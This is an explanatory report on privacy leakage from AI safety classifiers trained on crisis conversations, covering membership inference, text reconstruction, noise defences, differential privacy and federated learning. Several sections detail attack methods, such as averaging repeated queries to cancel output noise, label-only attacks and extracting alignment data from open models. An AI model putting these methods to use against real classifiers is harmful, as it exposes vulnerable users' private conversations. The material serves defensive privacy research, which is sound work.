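In May 2026, a team published the first systematic study of these attacks on safety classifiers, having run its experiments at the University of Sheffield with a grant from OpenAI. In the study, the attacker can submit any text to the classifier and see the resulting probabilities, but can't see the classifier's parameters. The attacker also has a reference classifier trained on similar data.

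The team trained two classifiers, A and B, on non-overlapping halves of a dataset. When A was the target, B served as the reference, and A's training texts counted as members while B's counted as non-members. The two then swapped roles. This design avoids a flaw in some earlier tests on language models, which took members and non-members from different periods. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program could tell those two groups apart without consulting the model.

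The classifiers read four kinds of input. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Input | Source | Training examples per classifier | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages | BeaverTails, a set of harmful and harmless prompts | 2,000 | 16 |
| Conversations with several turns | XGuard-Train and WildChat | 2,000 | 2,809 |
| Several conversations, labelled for distress | Psychotherapy and emotional-support dialogues, and WildChat | 800 | 1,587 |
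| All of these pooled | The sources above | 5,000 | 1,196 |

To build the classifiers, the team fine-tuned four language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters, three from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family.

Its new idea was to apply the likelihood-ratio score only to the texts for which the classifier gives the least probability to the correct label. High confidence usually comes from general patterns the classifier has learned, so it is weak evidence that a text was in the training data. Those patterns don't settle the label of an ambiguous text, so any extra confidence in the target classifier is more likely to come from memorization. For all four models, the attack was most successful on the tenth of texts with the lowest confidence and closest to chance on the tenth with the highest.

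On the distress classifier, the attacker correctly identified 19% of the flagged conversations as training data at a false-positive rate of 5%. This was 3.5 times as many as the best earlier method, which must have found about 5.4%. That is hardly better than guessing, since an attacker who labels a random 5% of all texts as training data will also catch 5% of the training texts, so an ordinary privacy test of this classifier would have found almost no leakage.

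The team also trained classifiers to detect depression, using posts from a Reddit forum on depression as positives and posts from forums on conditions such as ADHD and OCD as negatives. AUC measures how well an attack ranks members above non-members. The ordinary likelihood-ratio attack had an AUC of 0.606 on the smaller model and 0.652 on the larger, but 0.867 on both when limited to low-confidence texts. Harm categories also seemed to leak more when they called for more subjective judgment, which is also needed to decide whether a sad message shows a crisis. AUCs for "controversial topics" ran from 0.66 to 0.73, while those for financial crime and drug abuse were closer to chance.

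These results have large caveats. The attack on low-confidence texts used 20 examples per label, so its percentages are rough. The classifiers trained on a few thousand examples at most, while a company's classifier may train on far more, which usually reduces memorization. The longer conversations were synthetic.

### Cheap fine-tuning hides the leak

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices. They might expect a classifier trained this way to memorize less because relatively few numbers change. Results from the ordinary attack on single messages seem to support this, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.66 against LoRA classifiers and 0.70 to 0.87 against fully fine-tuned ones. Texts labelled unsafe looked especially well protected.

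But under LoRA, selecting low-confidence texts raised the AUC on that unsafe class by a further 0.04 to 0.08. The depression classifiers, on which the attacker reached an AUC of 0.867, also used LoRA. LoRA protects the easy examples, which were at little risk, but does not stop much of the leakage from ambiguous ones. On the distress conversations, it did not help even against the ordinary attack, which had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.66 with LoRA and 0.53 to 0.61 without it.

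The same gap between average and individual risk appears in medicine. *TRAP* (2026) describes an audit of medical imaging models in which the attack barely beat chance overall, yet could infer almost perfectly whether some patients' data had been used for training. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. A developer who reports only an average AUC could miss the risk to them.

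### Filtering, duplicating and paraphrasing

A developer could remove the vulnerable conversations before training if they were visibly strange. The Sheffield experiments measured how far each text was in meaning from its nearest neighbours, and the low-confidence texts were not significantly more isolated than the rest. That makes sense for the nurse's message, which is worded ordinarily and is hard only to label. However, *The Fourth Quadrant* cites work by Khalil and colleagues in which vulnerable examples were often unusual for their own class. A filter might therefore catch some of them, but a developer shouldn't rely on it, and it would also delete hard positives that the classifier needs.

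Duplication made things worse. Developers who have few positives often copy them so that the classifier doesn't learn to call everything harmless. Doubling the training examples this way raised the attack's AUC on low-confidence texts by 0.11, and quadrupling them raised it by 0.14, with the highest AUC reaching 0.955. On other texts the AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.59, so an average would again have concealed the damage. (Oversampling also has a cost under differential privacy, which formally limits what any such attack can achieve.)

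Paraphrasing the examples with a language model instead lowered the AUC by 0.08 when the paraphrases doubled the data and by 0.10 when they quadrupled it. The classifier was also more accurate than one trained on the original examples alone. The likely reason is that the classifier trains on several wordings of the same meaning, so it is less likely to memorize any one of them. No other measure in the study improved both privacy and accuracy.

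Paraphrasing may protect less well than this against a prepared attacker. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on slightly shifted copies of each picture. Test accuracy rose from 49.7% to 58.7% and the standard attack became weaker, but an attack that submitted the shifted copies became stronger, because the model had learned to recognise those too. By analogy, an attacker could paraphrase the nurse's message a few dozen times and check whether the classifier is unusually confident about all the versions. Until someone tries this on text, paraphrasing looks clearly safer than copying, but not dependable as a defence.

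### Does adding noise to the output help?

The Sheffield team's other defence needs no retraining. It adds random noise to the classifier's raw scores, or logits, just before they are converted into probabilities. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution whose scale, σ, sets the amount of noise. With σ at 0.1 or less, the attack's AUC fell by 2 to 5 percentage points and the classifier's accuracy by less than one. With σ at 0.5, the AUC against one small Llama model fell from 0.87 to 0.70. More noise also lowers accuracy more, by an amount that depends on the model.

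*Sampling Attacks* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) warns that an attacker can cancel out the noise by repeatedly querying the same text. In a classifier with two labels, the noise in the gap between the two logits has a standard deviation of 2σ, which is 1.0 when σ is 0.5. The attacker can recover that gap from each noisy probability and average the results. Averaging n answers divides the noise by √n, so 100 queries reduce it from 1.0 to 0.1. A single answer has that much noise at σ = 0.05, where the defence does little.

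The company could store each answer and return it whenever it receives the same text again. But the attacker could then change a comma, which would hardly affect the true score and would produce an answer with new noise. Limiting the number of queries helps more, if the company can tell when several accounts belong to the same attacker.

The noise can hinder casual attackers, but it carries no formal privacy guarantee. A guarantee requires a known limit on how much one training conversation can change the output, and ordinary logits have no limit. Rahimian and colleagues tested a version that shrinks large logits to a fixed size before adding noise. This does give a guarantee, measured by a number ε for the possible loss of privacy, but ε grows in proportion to the number of queries. At noise levels that kept the models useful, ε was already between about 500 and 10,000 for a single query.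 Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, regard a guarantee as meaningful only when ε is 1 or less.

### How worried should a developer be?

Precision matters here for the same reason it did with rare harms. Jebreel and colleagues compute an attack's precision from the share of members among the texts the attacker might test. If one candidate in ten really was in the training data, an attack with 19% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of

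(0.10 × 0.19) ÷ (0.10 × 0.19 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 30%

So seven in ten of the candidates this attack identified as members would be misidentified. If only one candidate in a hundred was a member, precision would drop to about 4%. Jebreel and colleagues would call an attack a real threat only if its precision was at least 95%, because below that a person can plausibly deny having been in the data. The depression attack did better, finding 31% to 38% of members at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision would be about 80% if one candidate in ten was a member, but 20 examples per label are far too few to measure a 1% error rate.

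Jebreel and Sánchez found other reasons for doubt when they tested the full likelihood-ratio attack with 256 reference models on images and shopping records. The attack was much weaker when the target's developer had taken ordinary steps to limit overfitting, and weaker still when the developer had started from a pre-trained model. Attackers made more mistakes when they set the threshold without seeing the target's training data. At very low false-positive rates, repeated runs of the attack also flagged different records as vulnerable.

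Only some of this carries over to safety classifiers. The Sheffield classifiers started from pre-trained models and stopped training early to avoid overfitting, but the low-confidence texts still leaked. Computing power is not a great obstacle, because the smallest classifier took eight minutes to train on one GPU. A suspicious employer or former husband may act on much less than 95% certainty. He may also start with better odds than one in ten if he knows that the person used the chatbot in a crisis and that the company trains on flagged chats. Finding training data may be harder. A good reference classifier needs labelled crisis conversations, which are scarce for attackers too, although public forum posts might be close enough.

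Most attackers also have far less access than the experiments allowed. Claude's users see only whether a helpline banner appears, not a probability. In a chat product, an attacker also can't submit the original transcript to a classifier that reads whole conversations, because the chatbot writes new replies each time. A classifier sold as a separate tool that accepts any text and returns a score is much closer to the conditions of the study.

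Hiding the score is not enough to protect the training data. In a label-only attack, the attacker makes many small changes to an input and counts how often the label flips. Labels on training examples tend to flip less often, so the attacker can use this count in place of the score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues matched the best score-based attack on images with about 2,500 queries per example, at a cost of roughly 25 cents. They also attacked a classifier trained on Texas hospital records, in a test where guessing would be right half the time. A defence that disguised the scores cut the score-based attack's accuracy from 84.0% to 50.0%, but the label-only attack stayed at 80.3%.

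These models were small and badly overfitted, and none of them took text as input. For language models, *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing label-only attacks are highly effective on fine-tuning data. To use such an attack on a chatbot, an attacker would have to send hundreds of slightly different crisis messages and record which ones brought up the banner. That is possible but slow and conspicuous, and a company could watch for it.

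### Can an attacker reconstruct the conversations?

An attacker who could extract training text from a classifier would not need to have a copy beforehand. Researchers have extracted training text word for word from models that generate text, including a production chatbot. Extracting it from a classifier is harder because a classifier is trained to predict the right label rather than the next word.

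In *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* (2022), Elmahdy, Inan and Sim planted sentences in a classifier's training data, then tried to recover words missing from them by checking which word made the correct label most likely. They succeeded "to some extent". In *Deconstructing Classifiers* (2023), Elmahdy and Salem made the search more efficient. They replaced the part of the model that outputs labels with the original part that predicts words, and used it to propose candidates. They then ranked the candidates by the classifier's loss.

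Even so, the researchers were trying to recover a single missing word from a short sentence they had written themselves. They planted "My social security number is 1974" five times in a set of restaurant and shop reviews, and "1974" ranked 547th on average among the candidate endings. They did much better with "King James is the best", where "best" ranked 13th, but that ending is easier to predict. The original language model, which had never seen the private data, ranked "best" in its top 128 predictions and "1974" below 8,000th.

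In *Text Revealer*, Zhang, Hidano and Koushanfar (2022) tried to rebuild whole texts. They trained a text generator on public data of the same kind and steered it towards sentences that the target classifier labelled with confidence. The output contained 84% of the distinctive words in a private set of Yelp reviews, but the generator alone, with no access to the classifier, produced 73%. Across their tests, the classifier added 6 to 11 percentage points. The rebuilt sentences resemble the private ones in mood and vocabulary but get wrong the particulars that would identify the nurse. On this evidence, reconstruction from a classifier is a much smaller risk than membership inference.

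### When the developer releases the weights

A developer who publishes a classifier's weights (its parameters) gives up most of the protections that come from controlling access. An attacker can then see exact probabilities instead of a banner, submit a complete transcript, and make unlimited queries without anyone noticing. They can also remove any output noise, because it is added after the model computes its output.

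Attackers may not need crisis conversations to build a reference classifier. Ran and colleagues used the public model that the developer had started from as their reference, and a LoRA model's documentation normally names that model. Comparing it with the finished model gave AUCs of up to 0.775, on a medical question set, even though the developer's settings were chosen to avoid overfitting. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the risk while keeping the model useful.

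Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the same pair of models, before and after fine-tuning, to select public web pages that could stand in for the private training data. A news classifier trained on the selected pages reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for one trained on randomly chosen pages and 88% for one trained on the real data. This method could help an attacker build a better reference classifier, but it doesn't expose anyone's private text.

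How the developer trained the model also matters more after release. Many safety classifiers are language models that write their verdict as a word, and some training set-ups teach the model to predict the conversation as well as the verdict. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows the risk of training a model to predict the conversation. Its attack prompted open chat models with the formatting markers that developers introduce in the last stage of training, and many of the texts they produced were identical or very close to real training examples. A developer can lower this risk by training the model to predict only the verdict, though the membership leak would remain.

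A company that finds a leak in a classifier on its own servers can retrain it or take it offline, but it can't recall weights it has published. Anyone planning to release a classifier trained on real crisis conversations therefore has to limit memorization during training. *SoK* (Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash, 2024), a review of fine-tuned language models, found that differential privacy combined with LoRA gave the best protection against membership inference.

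## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost when the harm is rare?

Differential privacy limits memorization by making training partly random, so that the classifier can depend only slightly on any one record. Suppose a developer could train on a set of conversations that includes the nurse's, or on the same set without hers. Under differential privacy, both sets must be nearly equally likely to produce any given classifier, so someone who studies the classifier can't tell with much confidence which set the developer used.

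Formally, let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one record, and S any set of possible classifiers. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. At ε = 0 this factor is 1, so no record has any effect and the classifier can't learn anything. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit. As a rule of thumb, δ should be smaller than one divided by the number of records, and ε is usually between 1 and 10 (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023, *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*).

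### What ε means to someone with a suspicion

Evidence multiplies the odds of a suspicion by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the suspicion is true to its probability if it is false. If we ignore δ, differential privacy caps that ratio at e^ε. Suppose the nurse's former husband thinks there is a 1% chance that her conversation is in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the classifier can raise those odds to at most 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. At ε = 8, it can raise them to as much as 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

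The same inequality limits membership inference. Let S be all the classifiers that would lead an attacker to conclude that her conversation was in the data. If it was, the chance that training produces a classifier in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, that chance is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

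| ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to at most | A 10% suspicion can rise to at most | Most members an attack can find at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 14% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 45% | 37% |
| 4 | 36% | 86% | nearly all |
| 8 | 97% | 99.7% | nearly all |

The Sheffield team's attack on a distress classifier found 19% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. If δ = 0, e^ε must be at least 0.19 ÷ 0.05 = 3.8, so taken at face value the result rules out any ε below about 1.3. The classifier had no privacy guarantee and a better attack might find more members, so the result doesn't show that ε was 1.3. Had the team trained at ε = 1, no attacker could have expected to find more than about 14% of members at that false-positive rate, whatever their computing power or background knowledge.

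At ε = 8, the formal guarantee rules out very little, although real attacks usually do much worse than it allows. Berrada and colleagues tested this by training half a million small image classifiers on data that included one conspicuous image and half a million on data without it. With 60,000 other training images and a stated ε of 8, their attack distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.72, which proved only that ε was at least 2.2. With 100 other images, the AUC was 0.91 and the proven minimum was 4.3. A crisis dataset is closer to the smaller one, so its developer shouldn't count on attacks doing much worse than the guarantee allows. At a stated ε of 1, the AUC was 0.54 with the larger dataset and 0.59 with the smaller.

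### What happens after training

Privacy losses add up when a developer reuses the same records, which is called composition. If two classifiers trained on the same records have guarantees of ε₁ and ε₂, their combined privacy loss is at most ε₁ + ε₂. A company that retrains every month on the same conversations at ε = 1 could have a total ε of 12 after a year, though tighter accounting may give a lower figure. Trial runs also add to the total if the developer uses their results to choose settings.

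By contrast, no computation on the finished classifier weakens the guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the conversations again. Whoever has the classifier can therefore compress it, query it a million times or publish its weights. This property is called post-processing. Repeated queries can't average the noise away, as they could with the noisy outputs in the last section, because the noise is already in the parameters.

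Differential privacy limits only what the classifier reveals because a particular woman's conversation was in the training data. If the classifier learns from other people's conversations that giving away a pet before a fixed date is a warning sign, her former husband can still run her message through it and get a high score. Differential privacy also doesn't stop labellers, engineers or intruders from reading the training file.

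### How DP-SGD trains a classifier

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It modifies ordinary training, in which a program repeatedly takes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on them.

1. Sampling. The program puts each conversation into the batch with a small, independent probability. An attacker can't know which steps used the nurse's conversation, and this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee.
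2. Per-example gradients. For each conversation in the batch, the program computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter to reduce the error on that conversation. Ordinary training needs only the average gradient of the batch.
3. Clipping. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction. A gradient of length 12 shrinks to a twelfth of its size if C is 1, while one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
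4. Noise. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve to every number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier. The program then divides by the batch size and updates the parameters.
5. Accounting. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps and gives ε for the chosen δ.

ε grows roughly in proportion to B√T ÷ (σN), where B is the batch size, T is the number of steps and N is the number of training examples. More noise or more data lowers ε, and longer training raises it. Developers usually choose ε first and use software to calculate σ. For instance, Berrada and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on 223,000 chest X-rays in batches of 4,096. They used 375 steps with σ = 1.64 for ε = 1, and 3,000 steps with σ = 0.91 for ε = 8.

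Large batches help because the program adds the same amount of noise to a batch's total gradient however many examples the batch contains. In 2026, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* fine-tuned language models in batches of 4,096, at ε of 8 and 16. Computing a separate gradient for every example also slows training. In the X-ray experiments, DP-SGD processed examples 6.5 times more slowly than ordinary training, and the run at ε = 8 took 42 hours of chip time, against about one hour for ordinary fine-tuning. That extra computing time is manageable for a small classifier.

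### Which unit the guarantee protects

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. It could be a message, a conversation or everything from one user. This choice, called the unit of privacy, matters as much as ε.

Suppose the nurse had 20 conversations in the training data and the developer trained with ε = 1 per conversation. Removing one conversation can change the probability of a given training result by a factor of up to e, so removing all 20 can change it by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Her own ε could therefore be as high as 20, which guarantees her practically nothing, even though the developer can truthfully advertise ε = 1.

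In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) report a guarantee of this narrower kind for the language model of that name, which has one billion parameters and which Google trained from scratch. The guarantee, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna say that the model essentially hasn't learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but may be able to supply one that occurs in many. They recommend user-level protection wherever data clearly belong to particular users, as chat logs do. Allan Brooks's million-word transcripts would fill at least about a thousand sequences.

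A developer can protect each user's full history by treating all of that user's conversations as a single record and clipping their combined gradient. Federated training often does this for each device. Keeping only one conversation per user also works, but it discards the history that shows a delusion building up. Either way, the guarantee protects the user who wrote the conversations. If four nurses on the same ward all complain to a chatbot about Carol, their supervisor, she appears in four users' records and gets less protection than any of the nurses.

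### Two positive examples in a batch of 4,096

At a base rate of 0.05%, a batch of 4,096 messages holds about two positive examples. Clipping limits each example's gradient to length C, so the two gradients add up to at most 2C, and only if they point in the same direction. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of σC, which was between 0.9C and 1.6C in the X-ray runs above. In a single step, the signal from the rare class is therefore at best about as large as the noise or a little larger.

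Over many steps the noise partly cancels out, while pushes in a shared direction add up. With 223,000 messages and the X-ray settings for ε = 1, about 110 messages would be positive, and each message would enter about seven batches. The nurse's message could contribute at most about 7C over the whole run. The noise in that direction would build up to about 1.64 × √375 × C, or 32C, enough to hide the message's contribution. If all 110 positives pushed the same way, their total could reach about 770C, far above the noise.

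In practice the total would be much lower, because gradients shrink as the classifier improves and no two messages have gradients in exactly the same direction. But the calculation shows which positives differential privacy makes hard to learn. Many people state suicidal intent in similar words, so their gradients reinforce each other and the classifier can probably learn the pattern. A veiled message unlike any other in the data has only its own 7C. At ε = 8, with more steps and less noise, its limit would be about 55C against noise of 50C, so it might have some effect on the classifier.

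The developer could discard most of the negatives at random so that positives make up more of each batch, but this also shrinks the dataset. By the rough formula above, training on a tenth of the data requires ten times the noise for the same ε, batch size and number of steps. With 2,000 positives and 2,000 negatives, a batch of 4,096 would be larger than the whole dataset.

### Weighting and copying the positives

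Outside differential privacy, developers often deal with a rare class by giving its errors more weight. *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) proves that weights applied before clipping leave the guarantee of DP-SGD unchanged. But such weights help little, because clipping limits every gradient to length C whatever its weight. If a positive's gradient has length 12 and C is 1, clipping reduces it to 1. A weight of 19 raises the length to 228, and clipping still reduces it to 1. Weighting makes a difference only for gradients already shorter than C, or when it shrinks the negatives' gradients below C. Applying the weight after clipping would give the positive 19 times the influence, but the developer would then need 19 times the noise for the same guarantee.

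Clipping stops any single example from dominating, but it doesn't even out the influence of large and small classes. *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance* (Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer, 2025) shows why. Gradients from the same class tend to point the same way, so after clipping they still add up in proportion to the size of the class. In a test on artificial data, basic private training fitted all 1,024 examples of the largest class and none of those in classes with 128 examples each.

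Tang and colleagues got better results with a corrected version of Adam, a common training algorithm that takes larger steps for parameters whose gradients are usually small. The noise added for differential privacy inflates Adam's estimates of gradient size. The correction subtracts the known amount of noise from those estimates without weakening the privacy guarantee. It raised accuracy to 47% on classes with 128 examples each, but accuracy reached only 9.5% on classes with eight. Both figures are for the training data, so they don't show how well the model would do on new cases.

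Copying the positives weakens the privacy guarantee. To balance 500 positives against 9,500 negatives, the developer adds 9,000 copies, so each positive appears 19 times. Removing one person's message then means removing all 19 copies, and Rosenblatt and colleagues show that a procedure with ε = 1 on the enlarged dataset guarantees only ε = 19 for the original one. To keep the guarantee at 1, the developer would have to train with ε at about 0.05. SMOTE, a popular method that creates new positives by blending existing ones with their nearest neighbours, weakens the guarantee more, turning ε = 1 into about 213 with 25 columns of data.

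In the last section, paraphrasing the examples made a classifier both more accurate and harder to attack. Treating each paraphrase as a separate record would bring back the copying problem, but a method that Berrada and colleagues describe for images may avoid this. It averages the gradients of several altered versions of a picture and clips only the average, so all the versions count as one record. A developer could do the same with paraphrases of one conversation, provided that the paraphrasing model works from that conversation alone. This would take more computing time, and the method has not yet been shown to help with text this rare.

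Rosenblatt and colleagues also compared four private methods on eight imbalanced datasets, at ε from 0.05 to 5. One method made a balanced artificial dataset under differential privacy, then trained ordinary decision trees on it, which keeps the privacy guarantee because of post-processing. The table gives each method's average rank among the four, where 1 is best.

| Method | AUC | Precision | Recall |
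|---|---|---|---|
| DP synthetic data, then ordinary decision trees | 1.45 | 1.45 | 2.26 |
| Private logistic regression | 2.77 | 2.62 | 2.20 |
| Private logistic regression with a weighted loss | 3.19 | 2.65 | 2.11 |
| Neural network with a weighted loss, trained by DP-SGD | 2.89 | 3.58 | 3.70 |

Synthetic data performed clearly best except on recall, where weighted logistic regression was slightly better. A high rank for recall means little by itself, since a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. The neural network had the worst precision and recall. In a separate illustration with two-dimensional data, it labelled everything negative.

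These datasets were tables with at most 32 columns and about 11,000 rows, and their positives were far more common than suicidal messages. The most imbalanced had 130 negatives for each positive, whereas a base rate of 0.05% means about 2,000. The method that made the synthetic tables works only with few columns, so its success doesn't carry over to text, where generating private synthetic data takes a language model. The neural network also lacked the pre-training that a safety classifier would have. The ranking is a good reason to doubt DP-SGD on small, imbalanced datasets, but it is weak evidence about which method would work best on conversations.

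Rosenblatt and colleagues' theory suggests that privacy adds more error as the positive class gets rarer. In a simple model with two overlapping bell curves and a fixed number of negatives, the error from having few positives grows with the square root of the imbalance, while the extra error from privacy grows in direct proportion to the imbalance. If positives were four times rarer, the first error would roughly double and the second would roughly quadruple.

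### Do rare cases have to be memorized?

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2019), which trained a model on handwritten digits. It cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500, so a batch of 256 held only two or three. Without differential privacy, the model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With differential privacy at ε = 6.23, it still recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. With gradient clipping but no noise, it recognised 93% of 8s, so clipping alone did not account for most of the loss.

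They found the same pattern in tweets. A sentiment classifier trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets when they added differential privacy. The test was somewhat artificial because they inserted an emoji that revealed the sentiment in 90% of the tweets. Still, a safety classifier with this fault would be more likely to miss people in danger who write in a less common dialect.

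*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on DP-SGD. It treats each class as a mixture of many small subgroups, some of which appear only once in the training data. Memorizing a single example helps with later examples of the same type, but gains nothing if the example is an outlier and no others like it will appear. The learner can't distinguish these cases, so it must memorize both kinds of example to capture the useful ones. The nurse's message may be unique, or it may be the only example so far of people who put their affairs in order before an anniversary.

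Differential privacy rules out this kind of memorization when ε is small. Suppose a classifier trained without her message has a 5% chance of labelling it as distress. If S in the definition is the set of classifiers that label it as distress, adding her message to the data can raise that chance to at most e^ε × 5% + δ, which is about 14% when ε = 1 and δ is negligible. The same limit that protects her from an attacker also stops the classifier from learning her case if nobody else's is like it.

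Feldman calculates the loss of accuracy for 50,000 training examples drawn from a mixture of 50,000 subgroups, whose sizes follow Zipf's law (the tenth most common is a tenth as common as the first). About 17% of the examples would be the only one from their subgroup. The best possible error rate is about 15%, and a learner that failed to fit these examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

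Later experiments on images and language support the theory. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test it on language. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that some of the theoretical work assumes conditions that typical datasets may not meet. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) connects the argument to DP-SGD by deriving an error from privacy that shrinks as a group's share of the data grows.

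In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested image classifiers at ε = 8. Without differential privacy, accuracy was nearly the same on typical and atypical images, but with it, accuracy was much lower on the atypical ones. Their analysis also implies that adding more atypical examples can stop helping once the noise added for privacy is large enough. A developer who works hard to collect more veiled messages might therefore find that they don't improve the classifier.

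### When the gap doesn't appear

Berrada and colleagues argue that earlier studies blamed differential privacy for problems caused by low accuracy. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune large image models pre-trained on public images. On one set of chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.900 without differential privacy, 0.892 at ε = 8 and 0.863 at ε = 1. On another set, the performance of the ε = 8 models varied no more across age, sex and race than that of models trained without differential privacy.

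They then trained models from scratch at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, after removing some of the cat pictures. With half or a quarter of the cats left, the private models did about as well on cats as ordinary models with the same overall accuracy. With a tenth left, about 500 cats, the private model never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was still around 75%. Cars are easier to recognise, but the private models also did worse on them than the ordinary models when only a tenth of the cars remained.

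The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's 500 eights and Berrada and colleagues' 500 cats each made up about 1% of the training data, and both teams saw serious damage at that level. Suicidal messages are about twenty times rarer. The reassuring X-ray results concern large demographic groups whose X-rays probably have much in common, so the model can learn about one group from the others. A classifier can't learn about positive conversations from negative ones in this way. Overall accuracy would also hide the problem, since a classifier that misses every suicidal message can still classify about 99.95% of messages correctly.

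Differential privacy also makes a classifier's performance depend more on chance. When Berrada and colleagues repeated training with different random noise, accuracy on individual classes varied widely, and in some runs the recall for cats was only about 0.45. Averaging the parameters over the course of training reduced the variation without using any more of the privacy budget. Training ten classifiers and keeping the one with the best recall would use more of it.

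Pre-training is the strongest reason for optimism. A language model pre-trained on public forums already associates giving away possessions with suicide, so it may need only a little more training to flag the nurse's message. In Feldman's terms, her message is no longer the first of its kind. The models in the cat example had no such prior knowledge because they were trained from scratch.

### Fine-tuning language models with differential privacy

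Results on text show how much the starting model matters. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models on 1,024 labelled examples for each of four tasks. DP training adds noise to every parameter it trains, so the noise does more damage when the developer trains more of them. The method therefore trains only some of the model's layers. To choose the layers without repeatedly using the private data, it first makes a small DP synthetic dataset, which takes 0.3 of the total ε, and tests different combinations on that. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa-Large, an older model that is still common in classification research.

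| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Which of five grades does a review give? | 48.3% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or have no bearing on another? | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Do two questions mean the same thing? | 78.6% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

A stricter guarantee barely lowered accuracy on the easiest task and lowered it by about three points on two of the harder ones. With a weaker model, OPT-350M, accuracy on the task about how two sentences relate fell much further, from 59.0% at ε = 10 to 40.2% at ε = 1, when guessing would give about 33%. LoRA was not reliably better than training the whole model. With RoBERTa-Large it was worse on average at ε = 1 and better at ε = 10, and with OPT-350M it was worse at every ε.

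These results make it plausible that a good language model, fine-tuned at ε = 1, could learn to recognise explicit statements of distress from about a thousand examples, but they don't show that it could catch rare or veiled ones. None of the four tasks has a rare class, and accuracy doesn't measure recall at the very low false-positive rates that a safety classifier needs. Performance also fell more on sorting reviews into five grades, which is closer to judging how serious a sad message is, than on sorting them into positive and negative.

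Fine-tuning with differential privacy protects only the fine-tuning data. If a chatbot company builds its classifier on a model already trained on users' chats, that model may hold traces of the nurse's conversation that noise added during fine-tuning cannot remove. A developer can avoid this by starting from a model that was never trained on those chats, or from one like VaultGemma, which was also pre-trained with differential privacy. VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization when Google prompted it with the openings of its training documents. But Sinha and McKenna judge it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, and a weaker starting model is likely to lower recall on the messages whose detection depends most on pre-training.

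This favours developers with a lot of data. A large chatbot company could gather tens of thousands of positive examples from different users, enough for many unusual phrasings to resemble something another user wrote. A crisis charity with fifty transcripts can't get both a useful classifier and a small ε from those alone, so it would need to pool data with other charities, which may not be allowed to share theirs.

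## Can a classifier learn from conversations that stay where they are?

Federated learning could let such charities train a classifier together without exchanging transcripts. The same method works with phones, each holding one person's messages.

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) described the standard procedure, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It runs in rounds:

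1. A central server sends the current classifier to a random selection of participants.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own labelled conversations, often going through them several times.
3. Each participant sends back an update, which is the difference between its new parameters and the ones it received.
4. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to participants with more examples, and applies the result to the classifier.

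Suppose a parameter starts a round at 0.50. Training raises it to 0.70 at a helpline with 300 transcripts and lowers it to 0.30 at one with 100. The average, weighted by number of transcripts, is 0.60. In tests by McMahan and colleagues, training longer between averages cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. This matters on phones, where sending an update is a bigger constraint than computing it.

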